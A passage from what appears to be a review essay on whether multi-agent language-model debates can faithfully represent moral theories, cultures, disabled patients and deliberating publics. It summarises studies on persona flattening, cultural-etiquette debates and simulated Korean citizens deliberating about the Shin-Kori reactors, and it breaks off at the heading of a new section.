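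An agent that argues faithfully for a theory should reconsider its verdict when the theory gives it a reason to. If the Kantian agent learns that the mother no longer understands any answer she hears, it has such a reason, because the lie may no longer interfere with any choice of hers. An opponent who only repeats that the lie would make the mother happier gives the agent no new reason to change its verdict. To measure whether agents respond differently to these two kinds of objection, philosophers would have to mark in advance which objections a defender of the theory could accept, and none of these studies did that.

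### Imitating a particular philosopher

Researchers can also ask a model to imitate one philosopher and compare the results with that philosopher's published work. According to the review *From Text to Discovery* (2026), experts could tell GPT-3's imitations of Daniel Dennett from his own writing more often than chance, but less reliably than researchers had expected, and other readers did worse than the experts.

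A model can imitate Dennett's style and examples and still defend a claim he would have rejected, so sounding like him is not enough for fidelity. The result matters to panel designers mainly because of the non-expert readers. If they can't tell a model's philosophy from a philosopher's, a hospital committee probably can't tell from a transcript whether the Kantian agent represents Kant correctly.

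Researchers could run a stricter test with a living philosopher. They could give her and the model the same unpublished cases, compare the verdicts, and ask her to mark every sentence in the model's argument that she would disown.

Such a test might also catch caricature, where an agent exaggerates its theory's distinctive features. Models often have the opposite fault. The philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* found them bland and too inclined to consider all sides, and Chiu and colleagues noticed that Claude's traces tended to recommend a nuanced compromise instead of a concrete step. A designer who corrects this with strict instructions may produce a caricature, such as the textbook Kantian.

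*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compares the views of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science with those of simulated populations. The simulations reproduced differences between the two professions, but the simulated views were more coherent than the real ones. If the same is true in ethics, ten simulated Kantians would disagree with one another less than ten real ones, and adding more simulated Kantians would make the Kantian position look more settled than it is.

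### Choosing among a theory's defenders

One might object that an agent can't be faithful to a theory because the theory's own supporters disagree about what it says. Kantians disagree about lies, and utilitarians about what well-being is. Even the definition of "Benthamite" utilitarianism in *MoReBench* allows well-being to mean the satisfaction of preferences, although Jeremy Bentham understood it in terms of pleasure and pain.

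The objection is a good reason to distrust any panel that reports "the Kantian view" of ventilators. But fidelity still has meaning, because a theory's defenders also agree on a great deal. No Kantian, for example, would approve of the lie to the mother merely because it produces the most happiness. Several arguments may therefore be faithful to a theory, but an agent can still make one that none of its defenders would accept.

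A designer can narrow the range by naming a version of the theory. The choice of version can matter a lot, as the two contract theories show. In Gauthier's version, moral rules come from a bargain that benefits everyone who takes part. A woman in the last days of dementia has almost nothing to offer the others, so it's hard to see how the bargain would protect her directly. In Scanlon's version, her complaint counts as much as anyone's, whatever she can offer. A persona file should therefore name an author, define the theory in a paragraph, and state its position on any disputed point that the case raises.

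If the designer has no reason to prefer one version of Kantianism, she can include two. The two Kantian agents should share one vote or, in a moral parliament, split the theory's credence. If they vote differently about the lie, the user learns that the answer depends on a dispute among Kantians. A single Kantian agent would have settled that dispute without telling the user.

The designer can also ask two philosophers who defend different versions of the theory to read the transcript. If both accept an argument as a fair statement of the theory, the agent has represented it well. If only one does, the agent has taken a side in a dispute between the versions, and the designer should note this in the transcript. If neither does, the designer should rewrite the persona and rerun the debate before anyone relies on the vote.

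## Can it speak for a culture or an affected group?

Philosophers can check a Kantian agent against what Kantians have written, and someone who rejects Kant's principles is no longer a Kantian. But people belong to a culture or an affected group because of their circumstances, whatever they believe. A disabled person who supports the reallocation rule for ventilators is still disabled, and nobody can tell her that she has misread the disabled point of view. There is therefore no text against which to check an agent that speaks for disabled people, and disabled people disagree with one another.

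To represent a group faithfully, a simulation must match the spread of its members' opinions. Suppose 60 per cent of disabled patients oppose reallocation and 40 per cent accept it. An agent that always opposes it expresses the majority view but misrepresents the group, and adding agents with the same persona would only make the group look more united. The designer could write six personas that oppose reallocation and four that accept it, but only if she already knew the split, which she would have to learn by asking disabled patients.

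Zohny's disability-rights advocate avoids part of this problem because an advocate speaks for a movement, and readers can compare the agent's arguments with the positions that disability organisations publish. Likewise, Church doctrine is a fair standard for judging a Catholic bioethicist, though it is a poor guide to what Catholics think.

### Debating other countries' manners

Cultural knowledge is easiest to test where there are agreed answers. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) uses NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model answers yes, no or neither to whether a character's behaviour is socially acceptable in the story's country. Each story comes with a rule of thumb. In an invented example, the rule is that guests take off their shoes, and the story describes a guest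 who keeps his on.

Ki and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven small open models. In each pair, the two agents answer separately, comment on each other's answers and then answer again. If they still disagree, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, reads the exchange and decides. Neither agent speaks for a culture, since both receive the same country and rule and differ only in their base model. Ki and colleagues suggest giving agents cultural roles in future work.

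| Method | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One small model, no rule of thumb | 48.6 |
| One small model with the rule | 66.9 |
| One small model that criticises its own answer | 68.9 |
| Two small models debate, coin toss if they disagree | 71.8 |
| Two small models debate, larger model decides if they disagree | 76.3 |
| The larger model alone, with the rule | 79.2 |

Telling the model the rule produced the biggest gain. Debate helped the small models, but a debate followed by a ruling from the larger model was less accurate on average than asking the larger model once. It also took about three hours 40 minutes for the whole benchmark, compared with under two hours.

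Much of the gain from debate seems to come from extra computation. Ki and colleagues also had Llama-3 and Gemma-2 each criticise their own answer twice, which took about as long as a debate. The two models averaged 71.0 per cent this way, compared with 71.6 per cent after debating each other.

Ki and colleagues also wanted debate to be fairer across cultures. They divided accuracy in each region by accuracy in English-speaking countries, so 1 means equal accuracy. The average was 0.905 for small models without the rule, 0.960 with it and 0.972 after debate, so here too most of the gain came from the rule. Ki and colleagues mistakenly write that the debating agents reached correct final answers in only 19.1 per cent of cases from the Confucian group of countries. By their own counts, both agents were wrong in 19.1 per cent of those cases and both were right in 66 per cent.

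### Five personas in search of common ground

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave their agents cultural personas in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*. The Western agent is a 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam who cycles to work, and her listed values are individual rights, freedom, rational analysis and utilitarianism. The African agent is a 30-year-old woman in Nairobi who works on community health programmes. Her values include respect for elders and Ubuntu, the idea that a person exists through other people. The other agents are a student from Guangzhou, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai.

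Each of these vividly described people stands for hundreds of millions of others. Ubuntu is best known as a concept from southern Africa, so even the Kenyan woman's values reflect a general idea of Africa more than they reflect Nairobi.

In the first round, each agent answers a question according to its culture. In the second, it sees the other four answers and is told to seek common ground while reserving differences. It has to turn details specific to one culture into general principles and finish with actions and examples that the cultures share. Another model then merges the five answers into one.

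Tan and colleagues wrote 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese about food, festivals, manners, daily habits and traditions. Judge models labelled each answer as leaning towards a particular culture or not, and the *no-bias rate* is the share labelled as not leaning towards any. With GPT-4o as the base model and questions in English, the rate averaged 47.6 per cent for plain answers and 57.6 per cent for debated ones across eight judges. When judges with cultural personas voted on each answer, the rate was 69 per cent for plain answers and 86 per cent for debated ones. In one example, the plain answers from two models featured dishes such as hotpot and roast chicken, while the debate added mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, an East African maize porridge.

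To find out which parts of the design mattered, Tan and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time:

| Version | No-bias rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full system: five personas, two rounds, common-ground instruction | 80 |
| No personas | 59 |
| No common-ground instruction | 61 |
| One agent | 60 |
| Three agents | 70 |
| One round | 53 |
| Three rounds | 64 |

Extra computation doesn't explain this gain. The version without personas still ran five agents for two rounds, and it scored 21 points lower. The gain required both the personas and the instruction, since removing either one lowered the score by about the same amount.

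The size of the gain is less certain. All the figures in the table come from one judge model, Qwen-32B, and scores varied sharply between judge models. For GPT-4o's English answers, the plain and debated versions both scored 99 per cent with one judge and 17 per cent with another, while a third judge scored the debated answers lower, at 21 per cent compared with 30. Tan and colleagues did not repeat their runs. They also appear to have compared different numbers of rounds on the same questions they used for the main results, so the 16-point drop after a third round suggests that the system depends on careful tuning.

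This method is a bigger problem for a moral panel, because answers score well when they belong to no culture. The Jordanian agent could be a caricature without lowering the score, as long as the merged answer sounded neutral. The instruction also removes the disagreements a policymaker would most want to see. If the five personas discussed ventilators, it would push them towards principles such as fairness and respect for patients, which all five could accept but which are too general for a hospital to apply. Both systems may help a model avoid cultural blunders, but neither study tested whether an agent can represent a culture in a moral dispute.

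### What members wrote and what outsiders imagined

To test whether agents represent a group faithfully, researchers need to compare them with its members. The most careful comparison is by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, were told to speak from the perspective of each identity and answered 100 times for each.

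Wang and colleagues then used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. With four models and six measures, this question gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, with 48 comparisons, the counts were 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people.

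When GPT-4 tried to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it might perceive the issue differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person trying to imagine blindness might well write that, but probably few blind people would start there.

Wang and colleagues think the cause lies in the training text. People seldom state their identity when they write online, so a text that mentions blind people may well have been written by someone who isn't blind. Giving a persona a name, such as Darnell Pierre, usually moved the models' answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did. This remedy isn't available for most disabilities, because a name doesn't show that someone is, for example, blind.

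The models also *flattened* the groups. Their answers varied less than those of real members for nearly every identity and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three points of a five-point scale across 100 answers. When answering as non-binary people, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that they used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to make its wording more random didn't solve the problem, because the text became gibberish before its ideas were as varied as people's.

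These models are now old. Wang and colleagues predict that newer ones will have the same limits as long as developers train them to produce the most likely online text. The prediction is plausible but untested, and the experiment is worth repeating with the leading models of 2026.

### Cheerful patients and agreeable doctors

Debates about ventilators particularly affect disabled people, whose experience models tend to portray too positively. For *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three models write 1,080 social media posts as people with a disability and compared them with about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people. Software classified between 96 and nearly 100 per cent of each model's posts as positive, but 53 per cent of the real ones as negative. Words such as "grateful", "journey" and "inclusion" were typical of the models, while "pain", "doctor",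 "job" and "unemployed" were typical of the Reddit users.

Part of this gap may come from Reddit, since people often visit such forums when something has gone wrong, and one of the six forums was for people with depression. But that can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o-mini wrote 60 posts as a person with depression and a classifier found no sign of depression in any of them.

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found a different distortion, in which models portrayed disabled people as lacking independence or treated disability as something to fix. An agent with either tendency would argue weakly against a triage rule that undervalues disabled lives. Zohny's advocate did object to bias in the survival scores, which suggests that a persona with a stated position is safer than one that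 only names a group.

Agents may also lose a group's priorities during discussion. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) asked agents representing a clinic's intake staff, doctors and schedulers to rate the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime. The ratings initially differed by role, but after three rounds of discussion the differences sometimes disappeared or reversed. A simple average of the original scores preserved the differences.

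In a second test, agents for patients, doctors and hospital managers chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department, such as one with shorter waits and one with fewer staffed hours. Their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Knowing the waits and staffed hours helped predict the choice better than the order alone in only two of six combinations of model and role. A patient agent that picks whichever plan comes first does not represent patients' priorities.

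Boresta and colleagues checked only whether their agents were consistent, not whether real patients or doctors would agree with them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared simulated patients with people. Both received a medical scenario and consulted a language model about the likely condition and what to do next. The simulated patients did better than the people and varied less. In 26 of 30 cases, their ten attempts at choosing what to do were all correct or all incorrect. Scenarios that were easy for the simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be easy for people, so a hospital that tested its advice service on simulated patients would get a misleading picture of where real patients struggle.

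The choice of judges also matters. In *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026), 40 nursing students talked to simulated patients, and eight nursing experts and four language models rated the conversations. Nursing experts can tell whether the symptoms make sense, but they know less about whether a frightened patient would say such things. No published study appears to have asked members of an affected group to judge an agent that spoke for them in a moral debate.

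A fairly simple study could test whether agents can speak for an affected group. Researchers could ask 50 ventilator users to write a few paragraphs on the four triage rules, have agents do the same, and remove the labels. Other ventilator users would then mark any passage they found false or insulting and guess which texts people wrote. The researchers would also need to compare the range of opinions in the two sets, because 50 believable texts that all reach the same conclusion would still misrepresent the group.

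### An empty seat or a simulated one

Supporters of simulated voices note that real consultations leave people out. Health researchers, for example, often ask patients to advise on their studies, but the volunteers come mostly from majority groups. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* discusses Panelyze, a proposed system in which Anthropic's Claude plays panels of synthetic patients from under-represented groups in a structured debate. Its developers present it as a first pass that would improve later work with real patients.

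The argument for simulating an affected group is strongest when realistically no one from that group would otherwise be consulted. A hospital that must write a triage rule overnight may have no time to find a disabled adviser, and an agent might raise an objection that the doctors would miss. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be defensible as a supplement when a study would otherwise cost too much or when taking part would distress people. For example, someone who depends on a ventilator could be distressed by being asked whether doctors should be able to take it away.

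Opponents reply that simulating affected people makes it easier to exclude them. A committee with a transcript in which "a disabled patient" accepts its plan may see recruiting an actual patient as an avoidable expense. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* criticises Panelyze's developers for claiming that synthetic personas can provide "lived experience", because a generated debate lacks the accountability and shared decision-making of real involvement.

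This worry predates language models. Wang and colleagues describe researchers who studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, and relatives who spoke for autistic people and asked for medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less stigma. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites evidence that disability simulations can lead people to judge disabled people as less capable.

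The two sides disagree partly about what happens to the seat if no agent fills it. They could settle part of the dispute by looking at the agents' mistakes. The agents in these studies erred consistently towards cheerfulness, uniformity and an outsider's idea of the group. If the mistakes were random, a simulated voice would often be better than none, but mistakes like these can lead a committee to believe that disabled patients are content, which an empty seat would not do.

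A committee that only wants arguments may not need an agent to pose as a disabled person. The objection that survival scores underestimate disabled patients' chances is equally good whoever makes it, and a doctor can check it against hospital records. Wang and colleagues found that personas built from random biographical details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, usually produced at least as wide a range of responses as personas built from race, gender or age. They tested this on only three questions, such as what harm might come from an app for renting other people's personalities, so it may not hold for medical ethics. *NeuroDivSim*, a tool for designers of computer interfaces, takes a similar approach. Its language model builds a set of assumptions about how someone might use an interface, which the designer can read and change, instead of speaking as a neurodivergent person.

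A committee needs testimony about some things, such as how it would feel to live knowing that doctors could reassign one's ventilator. An agent has no such experience to report, so the committee has to ask ventilator users, whether or not a decision made without them would be legitimate. Agents could still help the committee prepare by drafting questions, which the ventilator users should be free to reject or replace.

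## Do simulated citizens predict what a deliberating public would conclude?

Real publics sometimes deliberate and then vote, so a forecast of public opinion is easier to check than an agent's account of living on a ventilator, which only ventilator users can judge. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them information from both sides, let them discuss the question and survey them again.

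Simulated citizens have to match both the public's starting opinions and how those opinions change during deliberation, because errors in the two can cancel out and still give the right final percentage.

### What the designer knows about each citizen

Designers build simulated citizens from three kinds of information. The cheapest is a few demographic facts, which is all that Jang and colleagues gave their digital twins. Designers with more data can add the answers that the person being simulated gave to other survey questions, and those with a larger budget can interview the person for hours and give the agent the transcript.

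*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on the same 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, covering their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 played each participant without seeing that person's answers to the test questions.

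| What the prediction used | Answers that matched the person's (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4 |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| The interview | 69.4 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

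The best twins were 92 per cent as consistent with people's answers as people were with their own. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* cites an older figure of 85 per cent for interview-based agents. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the same scale. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that 75 per cent and people's own consistency (100 per cent) a twin closes. The best twins closed about two-thirds of it and the demographic twins about a twentieth.

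Demographic twins also resembled one another more than they resembled the people they modelled. They agreed with an agent that knew nothing about the person 75 per cent of the time, and with the person 61 per cent of the time. The best twins agreed with that agent 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (September 2026) reported on a study whose twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they modelled.

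Simpler methods can do as well as language-model agents. A conventional statistical model that used demographics and other survey answers scored 72.6 per cent on Park and colleagues' test, although it had the advantage of being trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a test on 1,511 Serbian participants, in which agents predicted whether a particular person would like or dislike a social media post. The agents scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier based on the words scored 0.36, so the agents probably relied more on the posts than on any insight into the individuals.

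Accuracy about individuals doesn't guarantee accuracy about a population, because guessing the majority view for everyone is often right but makes the simulated group unanimous. Park and colleagues found a milder loss of variety, with the spread of answers 70 per cent as wide among demographic twins as among real people, and 87 per cent as wide among the best twins.

### Eight questions for 640 invented Koreans

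Jang and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, first tested whether invented citizens have realistic opinions before they discuss anything. Each of their 640 personas came with demographic facts and a short life story. The researchers asked them to choose between two positions on eight questions from national surveys about the environment and South Korea's low birth rate. These are the results for GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study:

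| Position | Personas who chose it (per cent) | Survey respondents (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Put environmental protection before economic growth | 90 | 68 |
| Enforce environmental law more strictly before relying on voluntary efforts | 43 | 54 |
| Adapt to floods and heat waves before expanding renewable energy | 97 | 70 |
| Develop renewable-energy technology before recycling technology | 12 | 51 |
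| Promote flexible work for parents before raising parental-leave pay | 100 | 61 |
| Expand childcare support before improving school curricula | 79 | 58 |
| Help families through tax benefits before cash payments | 11 | 56 |
| Loosen income limits on housing loans before giving young families more priority for new homes | 98 | 53 |

The public was fairly evenly divided on most of these questions, but the personas usually weren't. The average gap between personas and respondents across demographic groups was 29 percentage points.

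The simulation also failed to show which groups were more supportive. In 110 comparisons between groups, the personas matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. For example, 53 per cent of Koreans over 60 favoured stricter enforcement, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. Among the personas, 32 per cent of the older group and 39 per cent of the younger group favoured it.

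The personas also varied less within each demographic group than real people did, a form of the flattening that Wang and colleagues found for identity groups. When Jang and colleagues used the original survey, which asks for first and second choices from a longer list, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 4 to 8 per cent of the time. Two personas matched on those traits did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time.

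Demographic facts narrowed the gap, but adding the life stories did not narrow it further. The average gap per question was 41 points with no persona, 39 when the model was told only to answer as a Korean citizen, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with the life stories added. An invented biography contains no evidence about what any real person thinks, which may be why the life stories helped less than Park and colleagues' interviews.

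The gap was about as large with the original, longer questionnaire as with the researchers' choice between two positions, so the format does not appear to explain it. The gap was 23 to 31 points in all six models they tested, and 33 points for American personas on American questions.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports much better results on group differences. Its system scored 84.3 per cent for getting their direction right, counting an answer that doesn't move as half right, while the Korean personas scored 49 per cent on the same measure. The European system had trained on surveys from the same families as the test questions, while the Korean personas relied on whatever the base model already contained. A system with relevant survey data may therefore predict group differences well, but this is little evidence of how well an agent with only a persona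 would do.

### Debates with nobody to debate

Jang and colleagues started each six-agent debate with three agents on each side. Before the debate and after every round, each agent chose a side in a survey whose answers were kept out of the conversation. The even split became a clear majority on six of the seven questions for which they could form balanced groups.

Groups that deliberated together usually ended in nearly the same place as *sealed monologues*, in which each agent saw only its own earlier speeches, so what looks like persuasion may not be. With GPT-6-sol, an average of 5.70 agents out of six finished in favour of putting the environment first, whether or not they could see one another. On childcare, the averages were 5.55 with peers and 5.80 without. For five of the six models, all but Qwen-3.8-flash, the 90 per cent interval for the average difference between the two conditions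 stayed within half an agent.

Peers had some effect, though the averages partly hide it. The debate and monologue versions of a room differed by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue did. The largest effect was on stricter environmental enforcement, the only question on which GPT-6-sol's personas were closely divided. An average of 2.50 agents supported enforcement after a debate, compared with 1.95 after a monologue. Interaction may therefore matter more on questions where the model doesn't already lean heavily to one side.

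The agents' own speeches seem to have caused much of the movement. When the researchers repeated the private survey without letting anyone speak, 16 per cent of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. In another test, every agent opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none later switched. When the researchers hid each agent's own speeches from the survey prompt, 47 per cent switched. Hiding a speech by a peer on the same side made no difference. The agents may be treating their earlier text as a commitment or an instruction, or continuing in the same direction, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

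Reading the transcripts would not have revealed the problem. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how well speeches justified their positions, two judge models gave debates an average of 1.95 and monologues 2.15. On most measures, rooms where nobody changed sides scored about as well as rooms where many did, or better. These ratings are rough, since two of the researchers who scored a sample by hand agreed only weakly about justification.

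People can change their minds by thinking alone, so the monologue result would be realistic if a group of real citizens reached the same conclusions without meeting. Jang and colleagues had no such group to compare with. Their surveys also recorded what Koreans thought before any deliberation, so a debate that ended far from the survey result might still have shown where a real discussion would lead. They needed data from a public that had actually deliberated to rule this out.

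### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, a South Korean citizen panel deliberated about the reactors Shin-Kori 5 and 6, whose construction was 28.8 per cent complete. The panel answered surveys at the start, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session.

Jang and colleagues chose the 498 respondents behind their twins to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, leaving out anyone who was undecided:

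| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologues | After discussion, with a reminder of the real person's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
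| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors. In all six models, a majority of the agents ended up wanting to halt construction, though GPT-4.1-mini's majority was very small. Before the agents read anything, only Claude Haiku 5.5 was close enough to the panel that the difference could be due to chance.

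The information stage shows why matching a single percentage proves little. After reading the summaries, GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were both within a few points of the panel, but their support for the reactors had fallen from a level that was far too high, while the panel's had risen.

Many panel members made up their minds, although the panel's figures look almost constant. The undecided share fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent, and support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent of the whole panel. When agents could also answer that they were undecided, between 11 and 67 per cent did so at the start, depending on the model, and between 0 and 27 per cent did so after the debate. A good forecast would have to predict which way the undecided people would go, and it is not clear that any of the models could.

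The agents did better on differences between groups. In 21 comparisons where real groups differed by more than five points, each model got the direction right at least 17 times, and GPT-6-sol got all 21. One likely reason is that these agents had a party affiliation, which the 640 personas lacked. The percentages for each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

Reminding agents of their real counterparts' first answers brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents took the side given in the reminder. Among agents whose own opinion had differed from the reminder, 88 to 100 per cent ended up agreeing with it. Agents for undecided respondents got no reminder because there was no answer to repeat, and these respondents' conclusions were the hardest to know in advance.

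When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. To check whether this knowledge affected the debates, the researchers also ran them with an invented plant name. With the invented name, no model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three got further away.

### Who made the argument

Another experiment helps to explain why debating agents behave so much like isolated ones. Jang and colleagues showed each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position and changed only the label giving the argument's source. With GPT-6-sol, 74.5 per cent of agents switched sides when the argument had no label, 33.5 per cent when the label attributed it to an expert, and 18.1 per cent when the label attributed it to another participant. When the label presented the argument as one the agent itself had just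 made, 92.6 per cent switched.

In all six models, an argument labelled as a participant's persuaded fewer agents than the same argument without a label. In five of them, it also persuaded fewer than one labelled as an expert's. The exception was Claude Haiku 5.5, where 18.7 per cent of agents switched for a participant and 14.7 per cent for an expert.

Deliberation depends on people being persuaded by good arguments from fellow citizens, so an agent that mostly follows its own earlier words will get little from it. Some caution about other participants would still be reasonable, since an agent might take an unlabelled statement as part of the official briefing and a stranger's statement as an opinion. People may make similar distinctions, but the experiment had no human comparison group to test this.

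### What the Korean study leaves open

The Shin-Kori panel spent three days on expert presentations, questions and moderated discussion, while the simulated agents had only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three short turns in a group of six. A simulation with a fuller briefing might do better. The panel's individual answers from the later surveys are not public, so the researchers could compare only totals and could not check whether any particular agent changed its mind when its counterpart did.

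The choice of models matters too. Jang and colleagues ran the agents with reasoning switched off, and several of the six models are the smaller ones in their families. They used Claude Opus 5.5 only to judge the speeches. The debates also covered only three policy areas in one country.

The main disagreement is about how much richer data would help. The Shin-Kori agents had the kind of demographic profile that barely beat a crude guess in Park and colleagues' test, so it is unsurprising that their starting opinions were wrong. Twins based on long interviews would probably start with opinions closer to the panel's, but it is less clear how an interview would make an agent respond to its peers. No published study appears to have compared a deliberation among interview-based twins with one among the same people.

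### Forecasting experiments and filling in surveys

The strongest evidence in favour of simulated people comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare the groups' average answers. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 such experiments, with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated the answers of invented participants, using their profiles and the material from each experiment.

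The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with a slightly different set of effects. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was probably not just repeating results from that data.

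Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that the model predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article in the German newspaper taz, human forecasters make the same mistake. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations between predicted and real effects, though they were still comparable with those of pooled experts. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that the simulation would help even a researcher who has good human advice.

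Simulated citizens can also fill gaps in real data. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero et al., 2026) used an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The study trained six language models on some of the choices, tested them on the rest, and compared them with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's.

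The models tended to predict individual choices better than the bundle rule, which assumes that voters agree with everything their candidate proposes. Few voters do, so the rule is fairly easy to beat, but the result shows that the models captured preferences that cut across party lines. Using a model to fill in the missing answers of a random sample of volunteers also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. The method still needs real answers from part of the population, unlike a simulation that replaces the population entirely. Whether such twins should act as delegates for real voters is a separate question.

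### Why good answers don't produce a good debate

These successes are compatible with the Shin-Kori failure, because the experiments measure differences between groups, whereas forecasting the outcome of a deliberation requires the actual level of support. Suppose 50 per cent of people support a policy after reading message X and 46 per cent after reading message Y, but the simulated figures are 90 and 82 per cent. The simulation correctly identifies X as the better message, although it doubles the size of the effect. That is good enough for a researcher choosing a message, but someone forecasting a vote would predict a landslide where the public is evenly split. Subtracting one group's figure from the other's removes any error that affects both equally, and a correlation is unaffected by errors that double every effect, but both kinds of error can make a forecast of a majority wrong.

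A lack of varied opinions among personas distorts a debate more than it distorts an average. In the Korean survey, 61 per cent of respondents preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay. Six people drawn at random from that public would include at least one supporter of each side about 94 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the personas chose flexible work, so six drawn at random would almost never include anyone to argue for higher pay. Jang and colleagues could not fill rooms with three personas on each side of this question.

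Deliberation also depends on how people respond to one another. Park and colleagues tested whether twins could predict this by having participants play games for real money, such as deciding how much to trust another player or contribute to a common pot. Giving the twins participants' interviews and survey answers did not make the twins' predictions more accurate, and no version predicted participants' choices better than the sample's average choice did. The twins' choices were closer than the participants' to those that earn the most money.

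*The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, as when a message persuades young people but not old ones. Deliberation involves many interactions, because whether an argument works depends on who hears it, who makes it and what others have already said.

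Finally, mistakes can build on one another in a debate, unlike in a survey, where one twin's wrong answer doesn't change the others' answers. Each speech becomes part of what the agents read next, and agents follow their own earlier words so closely that a slight lean in an agent's opening speech can become its settled opinion by the third round.

An organiser could still use one-shot predictions to prepare a real deliberation, for example to choose which draft of a briefing to test on people. The test can reveal things that a simulation can't. Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, showed 200 people plans for redesigning a street, based on a real project in Lausanne, and let them question an AI guide. The material, like the city's own documents, left out the cost, and 36 per cent of participants asked about it. As they point out, simulating an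 audience might have turned up the question but could not have shown the city how many people needed the answer.

Human stand-ins also have limits. At least 95 per cent of the participants approved of the redesign, but they were paid online and would never use the street. Most newspaper comments about the real project were hostile. People who write such comments are rarely typical, but some of them would have had to live with the result.

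## How much does the shared language model decide?

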